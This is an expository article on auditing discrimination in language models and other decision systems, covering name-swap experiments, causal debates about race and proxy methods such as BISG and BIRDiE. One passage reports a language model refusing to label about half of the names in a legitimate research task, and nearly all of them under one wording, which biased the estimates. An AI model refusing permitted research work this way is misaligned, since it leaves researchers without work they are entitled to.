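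These ratings come from people, and a language model may have different associations. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening by language models, therefore asked each model to infer the gender and ethnicity of every name it used. This is a sensible check, but a model's answer to a direct question can be misleading. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested what eight language models associate with Chilean surnames. When the models had to divide 100 points among schools or universities of different status, seven gave high-status institutions significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones. When the models could reply that a surname was not enough information, four did so every time, including three that had shown the association.

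A model may also recognise a name without acting on it. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points than common ones, the largest difference of the eight. Yet the surname made almost no difference when the model scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. An auditor who finds no gap therefore needs to know whether the model recognises the names. If it does, the result is evidence of equal treatment in that task. Otherwise, the audit has not tested for unequal treatment.

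### Why one name per group is not enough

Kenya is a country as well as a first name, and Ebony is a magazine. Every name has associations of its own, and an experiment with one name per group can't separate them from the effect of the group. If δ is the group effect and n is the extra effect of a particular name, then comparing Emily with Ebony estimates

δ + n(Emily) − n(Ebony)

Running both prompts 10,000 times would give a very precise estimate of this sum but would not reveal how much of it is δ.

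Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates show how much the choice of names can matter. White women's names had a higher average callback rate than Black women's names, but Emily's rate was 7.9% and Ebony's was 9.6%. The nine white and nine Black women's names in the experiment make 81 possible pairs, and in 12 of them the Black name had the higher rate. A researcher who used only one of those 12 pairs would have seen the opposite of the overall result. Some of this variation is chance, because each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. Black women's names were the only group within which the rates differed by more than chance would readily explain.

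Using several names per group helps average out the associations of individual names. Suppose a chatbot's suggested salary varies between names in the same group with a standard deviation of $2,000. With k names per group, the choice of names gives the gap between two groups' average salaries a standard error of $2,000 × √(2/k), however many times the auditor runs each prompt. That is about $2,800 with one name per group, $1,150 with six and $450 with 40. With one name per group, a gap of $5,000 or more would appear about 8% of the time even if the group had no effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* used six first names for each ethnic group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another audit of résumé screening by language models, used 320 in all, 40 for each combination of race and sex.

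Separate studies may also be skewed in the same way because they use the same names. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* took its names from Bertrand and Mullainathan and from the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, and Emily, Ebony and Darnell were on both lists. If something peculiar to the name Darnell affects the result, repeating the experiment with that name will not reveal it.

### Is it race or class?

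Using more names does not remove an association that most names in the group share. Readers who see Latoya or Tyrone may assume that the person grew up poor, and Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers were reacting only to this. They looked up what share of the babies given each name in Massachusetts had a mother who had finished high school, then checked whether names with better-educated mothers had received more callbacks.

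| Names | Mothers who finished high school, names in the experiment | Mothers who finished high school, all babies in the group | Rank correlation between mothers' education and callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 91.7% | 83.9% | −0.32 |
| Black women | 61.0% | 70.2% | −0.38 |
| White men | 91.7% | 83.5% | −0.03 |
| Black men | 66.7% | 68.9% | −0.60 |

All four correlations were negative, though they should be positive if class explained the callbacks. Aisha had the lowest callback rate of any name, 2.2%, although 77% of mothers who chose it had finished high school. Among mothers who chose Latonya, 31% had finished high school, and the name's callback rate was 9.1%. Bertrand and Mullainathan add that a better address raised callbacks, but no more for Black names than for white ones. If employers were mainly worried about a poor background, one might expect a better address to help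 Black names more.

This evidence is useful but not very strong. With nine names, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect of class. The test also uses the mothers' actual education, which employers did not know. The table gives some support to the objection, because the chosen names exaggerated the real difference in background between the groups. Among the women's names in the experiment, the gap in mothers' education between white and Black names was 31 points, compared with 14 points among all babies. For men's names, it was 25 points instead of 15.

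Later research added evidence that names carry information about class. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* (2004), Fryer and Levitt found from California birth records that Black mothers in poorer circumstances were more likely to choose distinctively Black names. They also found that, after they controlled for circumstances at birth, women with such names did no worse as adults than other women. This doesn't contradict the callback results. A name could keep someone from getting an interview without changing her life much if the same employer would have rejected her on meeting her.

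Names chosen to signal race also change people's impressions of social class, contrary to the usual assumption that the names in these experiments differ only in perceived race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) found this across five studies, with between 1,004 and 5,631 people in each. An auditor could try to match the names on class by choosing Black names that educated mothers prefer, but *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to recognise those names as Black. If the gap in treatment shrinks after such matching, it could be because class explained part of the original gap or because fewer readers noticed race.

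Auditors can more easily test whether readers just dislike unfamiliar names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no systematic link between a name's callback rate and how common it was. Abdullah X included ten rare surnames with no particular status as a control, and all eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare ones. Leaving the name out is not a neutral comparison, however. One of the eight models, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored candidates with any surname 2.7 to 5.8 points lower than candidates with none. An auditor who compared Lakisha only with a nameless user might mistake this general effect of names for an effect of race.

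Class probably contributes to some measured name gaps, but there is no good evidence that it accounts for Bertrand and Mullainathan's whole result. Whether auditors should try to remove its contribution depends on what counts as an effect of race.

### Can race be a cause?

Some statisticians doubt that race can have an effect in the experimental sense. They hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a cause must be something one could, at least in principle, change about a thing while leaving it the same thing. Nobody can change an applicant's race on the day an employer reads her résumé. If she had been white from birth, her school, neighbourhood and perhaps choice of career might have been different, so it is unclear what the researcher should hold fixed. On this view, the question of how her race affected the callback has no definite answer.

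A résumé that lists a historically Black college is a good test of the attempts to get round this. These American colleges opened before 1964 mainly to educate Black students, so listing one is both a qualification and a sign of race. Suppose researchers send out four versions of one résumé. The name is Emily or Lakisha, and the degree is from Howard University, a historically Black college in Washington, or from an equally selective university with mostly white students. The callback rates below are invented.

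| | Mostly white university | Howard University |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 12% | 9% |
| Lakisha | 8% | 8% |
| Gap between the names, in percentage points | 4 | 1 |

#### Race as something the employer perceives

James Greiner and Donald Rubin, in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), apply the rule about manipulation to the employer instead of the applicant. Researchers can't change Lakisha's race, but they can change what an employer believes about it. Lakisha earned her degree before the employer formed that belief, so researchers can also hold the degree fixed.

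This account fits the table. Being perceived as Black lowers an applicant's callback rate by 4 points. If the Howard degree leads three-quarters of employers to think that Emily is Black, her callback rate falls by 3 points, and changing her name to Lakisha can lower it by only 1 more. The small gap at Howard would then be another case where changing the name does little to change perceived race, not evidence that employers discriminate less against Howard graduates.

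The explanation works only under strict assumptions, which Kohler-Hausmann (2019) sets out in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. All employers must share the same idea of what it means to be Black, and it must not matter what led them to believe that an applicant is Black. The second assumption is doubtful here, because an employer may infer things about an applicant's education or interests from a Howard degree that they would not infer from a first name.

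*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (Weinberger, 2021) raises a more practical difficulty. Researchers change a name rather than a reader's mental state, and when a committee reads the résumé, it is unclear whose perception counts or at what moment. An auditor can avoid this problem by describing the treatment as a racial signal, which is what the experiment controls. That wording also suits a chatbot audit, since the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a language model perceives race.

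#### Race as a bundle of elements

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) divides race into elements, some of which, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, can change even if the whole cannot. Researchers can then either expose a decision-maker to one racial cue or compare members of the same group who differ in one element.

On this account, the name and the college are separate elements, and the table shows the effect of each. Changing Emily to Lakisha lowers the result by 4 points at the mostly white university and by 1 point at Howard. Changing the university to Howard lowers Emily's result by 3 points and leaves Lakisha's unchanged. These claims are modest and hard to dispute, but they do not give a single effect of race.

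Weinberger objects that the account does not explain why a name belongs in the bundle, since a name is not part of a person and employers care about Lakisha's name because it indicates her race. Kohler-Hausmann objects that taking the bundle apart assumes each element would have the same effect whatever accompanied it. The unequal gaps in the table are what we would expect if that assumption were false. Researchers can test it by varying several elements together, but only for the elements they include.

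*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) varied both the names and the colleges on résumés given to language models. The colleges were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known ones. A lower score for Howard than for Harvard could reflect the college's racial association or its prestige. Comparing Howard with an equally prestigious college that is not historically Black would better separate the two.

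#### No identical person of another race

Kohler-Hausmann thinks that both accounts leave the main problem unsolved. The argument has four premises:

1. Racial categories are the product of slavery, segregation and other institutions, not of biology.
2. Signs of race therefore affect what other facts about a person mean to people who live with those categories.
3. So two résumés that differ only in a racial name do not present the reader with two people who are identical except for race.
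4. Measuring the effect of race alone would require two such people.

It follows that no audit measures the effect of race alone, because there is no such effect. Most scholars of race accept the first premise. For the second, Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of an employer who knows that a city has neglected the schools in its Black neighbourhoods, and who may therefore read the same high-school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to regard a shove as violent if a Black person did it.

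Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also imagine telling prosecutors that a Black and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Although the location is the same, the cases differ because prosecutors would expect to find the Black suspect there but not the white one. Similarly, if Lakisha and Emily both have Howard degrees, Lakisha is a typical graduate and Emily is an unusual one, so an employer might wonder why Emily chose Howard. Perhaps employers know that Emily is white and are put off by a choice they don't understand. The four invented callback rates fit this explanation as well as they fit Greiner and Rubin's.

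This argument changes the class objection. If employers assume that Lakisha is poor because they think she is Black, that assumption is part of how they perceive her race. Matching the names on class would then remove part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that whether to match on class must depend on which assumptions employers may fairly act on, a question statistics cannot settle.

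The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. Weinberger agrees that race is socially constructed but denies that this prevents an experiment from detecting discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann had described an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Weinberger replies that if people made way for a commoner dressed in a cape, this would show that they treat Royals and commoners differently, even though it would not explain why Royals have their privileges. The test works because the cape reliably signals royalty, and a name on a résumé can reliably signal race in the same way.

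Weinberger's account requires researchers to change enough signals to alter the reader's impression of race while leaving the qualifications alone. They can't fully do both when the résumé lists Howard University, because changing only the name leaves a strong sign that the applicant is Black, and changing the college as well alters a qualification. For a clean comparison, researchers should therefore use colleges with no strong racial association and report results for historically Black colleges separately.

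Weinberger's approach also implies, awkwardly, that an employer who rejects a white applicant in the mistaken belief that he is Black has not racially discriminated against him, because the signal was wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite legal scholars who disagree, arguing that the employer is still acting on the harmful social meaning of race. The disagreement matters for chatbots, which may have only a user's name, such as Jamal. If the name lowers the salary suggested to a white Jamal, it has caused worse treatment under the causal definition used here for chatbots, whether the model inferred the wrong race or none.

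### If the strongest objection is right

Kohler-Hausmann does not dismiss audits, and in a later paper Kohler-Hausmann and Hu explicitly accept many of the audits' conclusions. Even if no experiment can isolate race, randomly assigning names still shows that changing the name changed the response to a particular text. The objection rules out inferring an effect of race alone from that result, as if the 3.2-point callback gap measured something that would stay the same with other names and other résumés.

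To call the difference racial discrimination, the researcher must also assume that people with these names and these credentials ought to receive the same response. This moral premise is often so widely shared that nobody mentions it. Kohler-Hausmann gives an example about sex in which people would disagree. A man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs wearing identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. Whether this is sex discrimination depends on what one thinks employers may expect men and women to wear, and matching the applicants' clothes more closely would not settle the question.

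The premise that a name should not change the answer is easy to defend for a salary question, since few people think a project manager called Lakisha should ask for less than an equally experienced one called Emily. If a chatbot consistently suggests lower salaries across 40 well-recognised Black names, the auditor can say that it gives worse salary advice to users with such names, whether the model is responding to race, class or an inseparable mixture of the two. A finding of no difference shows only that these names did not change the answers to these prompts. The same chatbot might still answer differently when a user mentions Howard University.

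## Estimating group gaps when nobody's group is recorded

A name swap can't show whether a chatbot's Black users actually receive lower salary figures than its white users. Measuring that gap requires a way to work out each user's group, which operators seldom record.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, describe the same problem in American lending and health care. Lenders are generally not allowed to collect an applicant's race, except for mortgages, yet they must not discriminate by race. Health insurers lack race data on most of their members. Analysts in both industries therefore infer race from proxies. The same statistical methods would apply to salary suggestions. These methods estimate a group gap, not disparate treatment, and some give wrong estimates if the decision-maker reacts to names.

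### Estimating one person's group

BISG, the standard method for race, begins with census figures on how people with a given surname divide among racial groups. It then updates those shares using the person's address. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

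Suppose a country has 200 million white people, 40 million Black people and nobody else. A user's surname is Jefferson, and 75% of people with that name are Black. She lives in a census tract (an area of a few thousand people) with 3,600 white and 400 Black residents.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people called Jefferson | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Share of the group living in the tract, per 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
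| Product | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Probability | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The tract is 10% Black and the country is 17% Black, so her address lowers the probability that she is Black from 75% to 62.5%. If she lived in a tract with 2,000 residents from each group, the probability would rise to 94%.

The formula assumes that surname and location are independent within each group. In the example, a Black person called Jefferson must be as likely to live in the tract as any other Black person, and the same must hold for white people. This assumption can fail when relatives who share a surname live near each other. It can also fail because the census groups are broad: the Asian category includes people of Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese descent, who tend to have different surnames and live in different places. The census data also have errors, such as undercounts of minorities.

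BISG still works fairly well for predicting race. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) tested it on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race when they registered. The group BISG rated most likely was correct for 79.6% of them, about 9 percentage points better than guessing "white" for everyone. Researchers also generally find the probabilities well calibrated, meaning that about 62.5% of people with a 62.5% probability of being Black are Black.

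### From probabilities to a gap

An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. Classification puts each person in the likeliest group, or in any group whose probability exceeds a cut-off, and then compares the groups' averages. Weighting counts the user called Jefferson as 0.625 of a Black user and 0.375 of a white one. If p is each person's probability of belonging to a group and Y is the outcome, the weighted average for the group is

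Σ pY / Σ p

Classification shrinks the gap even when its mistakes are random. Suppose that 80% of the people an auditor assigns to group A really belong to it, as do 20% of those the auditor assigns to group B. Suppose also that the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome once we know a person's true group, so that A's members receive the same average figure whether or not the auditor classifies them correctly. If the true averages are μA and μB, the measured gap is

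(0.8μA + 0.2μB) − (0.2μA + 0.8μB) = 0.6(μA − μB)

With true averages of $88,000 and $72,000, the auditor would find $84,800 and $75,200. The $16,000 gap would look like $9,600, no matter how many users the auditor studied. This shrinkage is called attenuation. An auditor who knew the 80% and 20% figures could correct for it by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, but only if the mistakes were unrelated to the outcome.

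In this example, weighting does worse than assigning each person to a group, even though it accounts for the uncertainty. Suppose the two assigned groups are equally large, and members of the first have an 80% probability of belonging to A while members of the second have a 20% probability. The weighted average for A is 0.8 × $84,800 + 0.2 × $75,200, or $82,880. For B it is $77,120. The measured gap is $5,760, or 36% of the true gap, because each assigned group's average already mixes members of A and B, and weighting mixes the averages again.

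### When the mistakes depend on the outcome

Mistakes in proxy inference are rarely random. A Black family in a rich, mostly white neighbourhood is more likely than other Black families to be classified as white, and its income probably also improves its chance of getting a loan. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) analyses how such patterns bias the measured gap.

Their examples use two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poorer one has 30 of A and 70 of B. An auditor who knows only where people live classifies everyone in the richer neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poorer one as B. Banks 1 and 2 in the table are their examples, while Bank 3 shows the opposite bias.

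| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the richer neighbourhood, A / B | 100% / 100% | 70% / 80% | 70% / 30% |
| Approval rate in the poorer neighbourhood, A / B | 0% / 0% | 20% / 30% | 70% / 30% |
| True gap, in percentage points | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Gap by classification | 100 | 46 | 16 |
| Gap by weighting | 40 | 18.4 | 6.4 |

Bank 1 considers only the neighbourhood. The 30 members of B in the richer neighbourhood all get loans, but the auditor counts them as members of A, which makes B look worse off than it is. Bank 2 favours B within each neighbourhood, and the same kind of error turns a gap of 10 points into one of 46. Bank 3 considers only the group. Within each true group, its approvals are unrelated to the auditor's mistakes, so those mistakes shrink the measured gap, as in the salary example.

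The bias of weighting follows a simpler rule. As the sample grows, the error in a group's weighted average approaches

−E[Cov(M, Y | Z)] / P(M = 1)

where M is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and Z stands for the proxies, such as surname and address. The covariance shows whether members do better than non-members who have the same proxies. If members of A do better than members of B with the same surname and address, weighting understates A's advantage. If they do worse, weighting overstates it, as with Bank 2. If they do equally well, as with Bank 1, weighting gives the right answer.

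Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. They inferred race from location alone, because the public data leave out surnames. Classification overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the classification cut-off from 50% to 90% left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%, and tended to make the overstatement worse. There is no way to tell from the data which cut-off is right, so two auditors with the same records could report quite different gaps.

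McCartan and colleagues point out that weighting would be unbiased for an algorithm if the auditor based the probabilities of group membership on everything the algorithm used. That may be feasible for a credit score with a dozen inputs. A chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation, so the auditor would need calibrated probabilities based on all of it, rather than on just a surname and address.

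### What unlinked records can establish

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can calculate every gap consistent with the data. Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor with two sets of records. One contains decisions and proxies, the other contains groups and proxies, and nothing links the individuals in one set to those in the other.

Bank 3 shows why this usually leaves the gap undetermined. The auditor knows that 58 of the 100 people in the richer neighbourhood got loans and that 70 of the 100 belong to A. At least 28 people must be in both categories, since 58 + 70 is 128, and at most 58 can be. In the poorer neighbourhood, where 42 people got loans and 30 belong to A, the overlap can be anything from 0 to 30. Altogether, between 28 and 88 of A's 100 members got loans, and B's members got the rest of the 100 loans. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 44 points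 in B's favour to 76 points in A's favour. In general, if a share p of the people with the same proxies belong to the group and a share y have the outcome, the share in both categories is

at least max(0, p + y − 1) and at most min(p, y)

Better proxies would narrow this range, as would outcomes that the proxies predict well, but adding more people would not. For Bank 1 the range shrinks to a single value, the true gap of 40 points, because everyone in the richer neighbourhood got a loan and nobody in the poorer one did.

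Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide enough to contain zero too, so an auditor could not have told which group had the higher approval rate. This was not a test of BISG, because it did not use surnames, which would have made the proxies stronger.

The bounds were more useful in a study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Certain genetic variants affect the dose and are also strongly related to race, which makes them good proxies. With these proxies, the bounds were enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. Few chatbot operators have proxies that strong, so an auditor who wants a single figure will usually have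 to make an assumption.

### Surnames as an instrument

McCartan and colleagues propose a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which assumes that surname does not help predict the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. For instance, white voters called Smith must be as likely to be Democrats as white voters called Thomas in the same area. Under this assumption, surname is an instrument for race, meaning that within an area it is related to the outcome only through race.

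Suppose that in one town 90% of people with one surname are Black, 20% of people with another are Black, and everyone else is white. Of the people with the mostly Black surname, 66% are registered Democrats, compared with 31% of those with the other. If b and w are the shares of the town's Black and white residents who are Democrats, then

0.9b + 0.1w = 0.66
0.2b + 0.8w = 0.31

The solution is b = 71% and w = 21%, a gap of 50 points. The same gap follows from the differences between the surnames, which are 70 points in the share who are Black and 35 points in registration. A 100-point difference in the share who are Black would therefore correspond to a 50-point difference in registration.

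Real data contain thousands of surnames, which give far more equations than unknowns. To fit them together, BIRDiE estimates how party registration varies by race, uses each voter's party to update the BISG probability of that voter's race, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

The North Carolina voters provided a test, because their self-reported race gives the true answer.

| Method | Black voters' lead over white voters in Democratic registration, in percentage points |
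|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 |
| Weighting | 24.1 |
| Classification | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 |

All three estimates used the same BISG probabilities. BIRDiE's estimate of the gap was off by 6.1 points and the weighting estimate by 30.5, so BIRDiE's error was 80% smaller. Across the study's comparisons of party registration, BIRDiE reduced the error by up to 84%.

McCartan and colleagues also looked for violations of their assumption. They sorted surnames into nine groups by likely national origin and found that these groups still slightly predicted party among people of the same race and county. Including the groups in the model changed the estimated registration rates by only 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 at most. Leaving out national origin therefore seems to have little effect on this estimate, although it could matter more for other outcomes.

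Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, repeated the test on a different sample of North Carolina voters. The true gap was 52.9 points and BIRDiE estimated 54.1. When they inferred race from surnames alone and let the relationship between race and party vary by county, BIRDiE understated the gap by 9 to 12 points. The evidence for BIRDiE is strong for party registration in North Carolina, but it comes from one state and mostly one outcome.

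#### If the chatbot reacts to surnames

McCartan and colleagues acknowledge that BIRDiE's assumption rules out discrimination based on surnames. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that can see surnames, for instance in résumés that users paste in.

Suppose a chatbot suggests $92,000 to every user with the surname whose holders are 90% Black and $100,000 to every user with the surname whose holders are 20% Black, regardless of the user's race. If equal numbers of users have each surname, white users receive about $5,700 more than Black users on average. BIRDiE's equations assume that race accounts for the whole difference between the surnames, so they would give a gap of $8,000/0.7, or about $11,400. They would also put white users' average at about $102,300, which is more than anyone received. Weighting would give the correct gap, because in this example the surname alone determines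 the chatbot's answer.

The best method therefore depends on whether the chatbot reacts to surnames. Swapping surnames could help show whether it does, so a test for disparate treatment can be useful even to an auditor who only wants to measure the gap. The problem is smaller but remains if the chatbot is given only first names, because a first name can suggest the same national origin as a surname.

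### Proxies fitted to their context

BISG relies on figures for the general population, but a lender's customers or a chatbot's users may differ from that population. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the probabilities using a sample of people from the relevant setting whose race is known. It also uses the outcome as evidence about race. For example, if most Black voters in an area are Democrats, learning that someone is a Democrat should raise the probability that they are Black.

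One of their methods, contextual BISG, estimates the racial make-up of the people in each area who have the same outcome. It adds the sample's counts to a scaled-down version of the census counts:

estimated share of a group = (η × census count + sample count) / the same sum over all groups

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the census. Suppose the census counts 5 white, 3 Black and 2 Hispanic residents, and the sample of people with the outcome contains 2, 3 and 1. The Black share is 30% in the census and 50% in the sample. With η at 0.25, the estimate is (0.25 × 3 + 3) / (0.25 × 10 + 6), or 44%. The method then combines these shares with surname data as BISG does. It assumes that within each race surname is unrelated to both location and outcome, so it shares BIRDiE's weakness if decisions depend on surnames.

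Their other method trains a machine-learning model to predict race from the outcome, an existing proxy's probabilities, and any other useful data. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that both methods improved estimates of disparities in home-loan and voter data.

They also prove that the estimated gap is unbiased if the probabilities satisfy mean consistency, which means that their average among people with each outcome is right, even if some individual probabilities are wrong. If 30% of successful loan applicants are Black, their probabilities of being Black must average 30%, and the average among rejected applicants must match the true share there too. The auditor then has the right totals for Black applicants who got loans and for all Black applicants, and can calculate their approval rate from these.

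A chatbot operator could probably meet this condition only by asking some users for their race. If those who agree to answer ask about different jobs than other users do, the adjusted probabilities will fit them but not users as a whole.

### Language models as name classifiers

Auditors can also ask a language model, separate from the chatbot under audit, to guess a person's group from a name.

Pipal and colleagues compared three language models with seven traditional tools, including pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files. Their North Carolina sample had 19,998 voters with self-reported race. The share of registered Democrats was 52.9 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters, and white voters were 4.3 years older on average. The table shows the error in each gap when it is estimated from each tool's labels. A negative error means that the estimated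 gap was too small.

| Tool | Voters labelled | Correct among those labelled | Error in the registration gap, in points | Error in the age gap, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | −19.1 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | −27.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | −34.4 | +0.5 |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | −25.7 | −0.5 |
| BISG with census tracts | 99.6% | 74.1% | −24.0 | −2.7 |

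Haiku appears the most accurate, but its apparent advantage over pyethnicity came from skipping hard names. It labelled only half of the voters, and for most of the rest it refused or answered "Unknown". On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was correct 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%. When the researchers kept only the half of the sample about which pyethnicity was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

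Skipping names also biased the results. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Leaving them out made Black voters seem younger and increased the estimated age gap. Missing labels accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years of error. Using pyethnicity to label the voters Haiku had skipped reduced the error in the age gap to 0.1 years. The registration gap was still 26.2 points too small, because filling in missing labels does not correct wrong ones.

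Classification understated the registration gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. Only BIRDiE's estimates came close to the true gap, so the choice of estimator mattered more for this gap than the choice of classifier. Adding the language models' guesses to BISG raised the share of voters it classified correctly from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but did not demonstrably improve BIRDiE's estimates. The models' guesses drew on the same surnames as BISG, so the combined probabilities counted some evidence twice and became overconfident.

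These are older models, and newer ones may decline different names. Refusals also depend on the wording of the request. Haiku refused 99% of names when the researchers asked about "ethnic or cultural background". An auditor who uses a language model should report which people it left unlabelled as well as how accurate it was.

### Regression audits and disparate treatment

Auditors often run a regression to try to turn a group gap into something closer to a measure of disparate treatment. They include race along with other characteristics, such as age and income, and interpret the coefficient on race as the difference between otherwise similar people. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have considered or allowed inferred race in such tests.

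Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show what happens when the auditor replaces true race with the likeliest group. Without other characteristics in the regression, the average for each inferred group is a mixture:

average for an inferred group = Σ (share of the inferred group who truly belong to group k) × (true average for group k)

Researchers linked about 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car-insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for voters who reported their race as Black than for those who reported it as white. The researchers then inferred race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. Only 74% of the people it labelled Black were Black, and most of the others were white. This mixing of races would by itself put the average for people labelled Black $2.08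 above the true white average. It would put the average for people labelled white $0.37 above the true white average, because 11% of them were Black. The measured gap would then be $1.71, about a third too small.

With inferred race, the researchers measured a gap of $3.42, almost 30% too large. Errors in the inferred race varied with the racial make-up and wealth of each ZIP code, and premiums varied by ZIP code too. This is the same kind of bias as in Chen and colleagues' neighbourhoods, and it outweighed the mixing. After controlling for age, sex, and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74). Because the premiums came from ZIP-code averages rather than individual policies, the size of the bias may be different for a real insurer, but the data show that inferred race can distort a regression in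 either direction.

Even with perfect records of race, a group gap would not measure disparate treatment. In these data, the researchers assigned each premium by ZIP code, age and sex, so a Black voter and a white voter who match on all three have the same premium. Race has no separate effect, yet the regression with self-reported race and all those controls leaves a gap of $1.74. This gap remains because income, poverty and unemployment do not capture every difference between ZIP codes that affects premiums.

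A regression on chatbot records would face the same difficulty. If requests differed only in whether they were about engineering or administrative jobs, controlling for the type of job would be enough to recover the effect of the user's name. But real users also differ in experience, location, confidence, the detail they give and what they have told the chatbot before. The auditor would have to measure every difference between the groups that affects the answer.

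## Inferred demographics in platform records and chat logs

Companies and government agencies have used inferred demographics to look in their own records for disparities between groups. Airbnb is a useful example because outside researchers had already run a correspondence audit on the rental platform, so the two methods can be compared in the same market.

### Airbnb's field experiment

For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) messaged about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five American cities in July 2015. They used 20 guest accounts that had no photo and were identical except for the name. Ten had distinctively Black names and ten had distinctively white ones, all from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list. Each host received a message from one randomly chosen account, asking about a weekend roughly eight weeks away.

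Airbnb hosts said yes to about 50% of the guests with white names and 42% of those with Black names. This 8-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap appeared among Black and white hosts, in shared homes and whole apartments, and at high and low prices. It disappeared among hosts whose recent reviewers included a Black guest, which suggests that only some hosts discriminated. The researchers had hoped for about 10,000 responses, but Airbnb shut down their accounts. They warn that the names may have signalled social class as well as race.

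The experiment estimates how a name affects hosts' treatment of a new guest with no photo and no reviews. Real guests build up reviews, choose where to apply, and sometimes use Instant Book, which confirms a stay without the host's approval. The 8-point gap is therefore good evidence of disparate treatment by hosts, but it doesn't measure how often real Black guests fail to get a booking.

### How Project Lighthouse works

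Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure such gaps among its actual guests in the United States. The project groups guests by perceived race, the race other people assign to them after seeing their first name and profile photo. Airbnb chose this measure because discrimination generally depends on how one person perceives another. The company rejected BISG after internal research found the method too inaccurate to measure the gap precisely, and it did not want software to guess race from faces.

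The privacy method keeps anyone from easily connecting a guest's account to a perceived race. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain it with five imaginary guests:

| Guest | Requests before anonymisation | After anonymisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 accepted, 1 rejected | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
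| 2 | 1 accepted, 2 rejected | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 3 and 4 | 2 accepted, 1 rejected each | Unchanged |
| 5 | 11 accepted, 1 rejected | Removed |

1. A data scientist at Airbnb counts each guest's accepted and rejected requests.
2. Software alters the counts until every row is identical to at least k − 1 others, a property called k-anonymity. In the table k is 2. The software averages the rejections of guests 1 and 2, and it removes guest 5, whose 11 acceptances would be easy to recognise.
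3. The software replaces each account number with a random row number and keeps no list connecting the two.
4. A separate file pairs the row numbers with first names and photos. The software encrypts it so that only an outside research partner can open it. The partner's staff decide which race they perceive and send back the row numbers with their answers.
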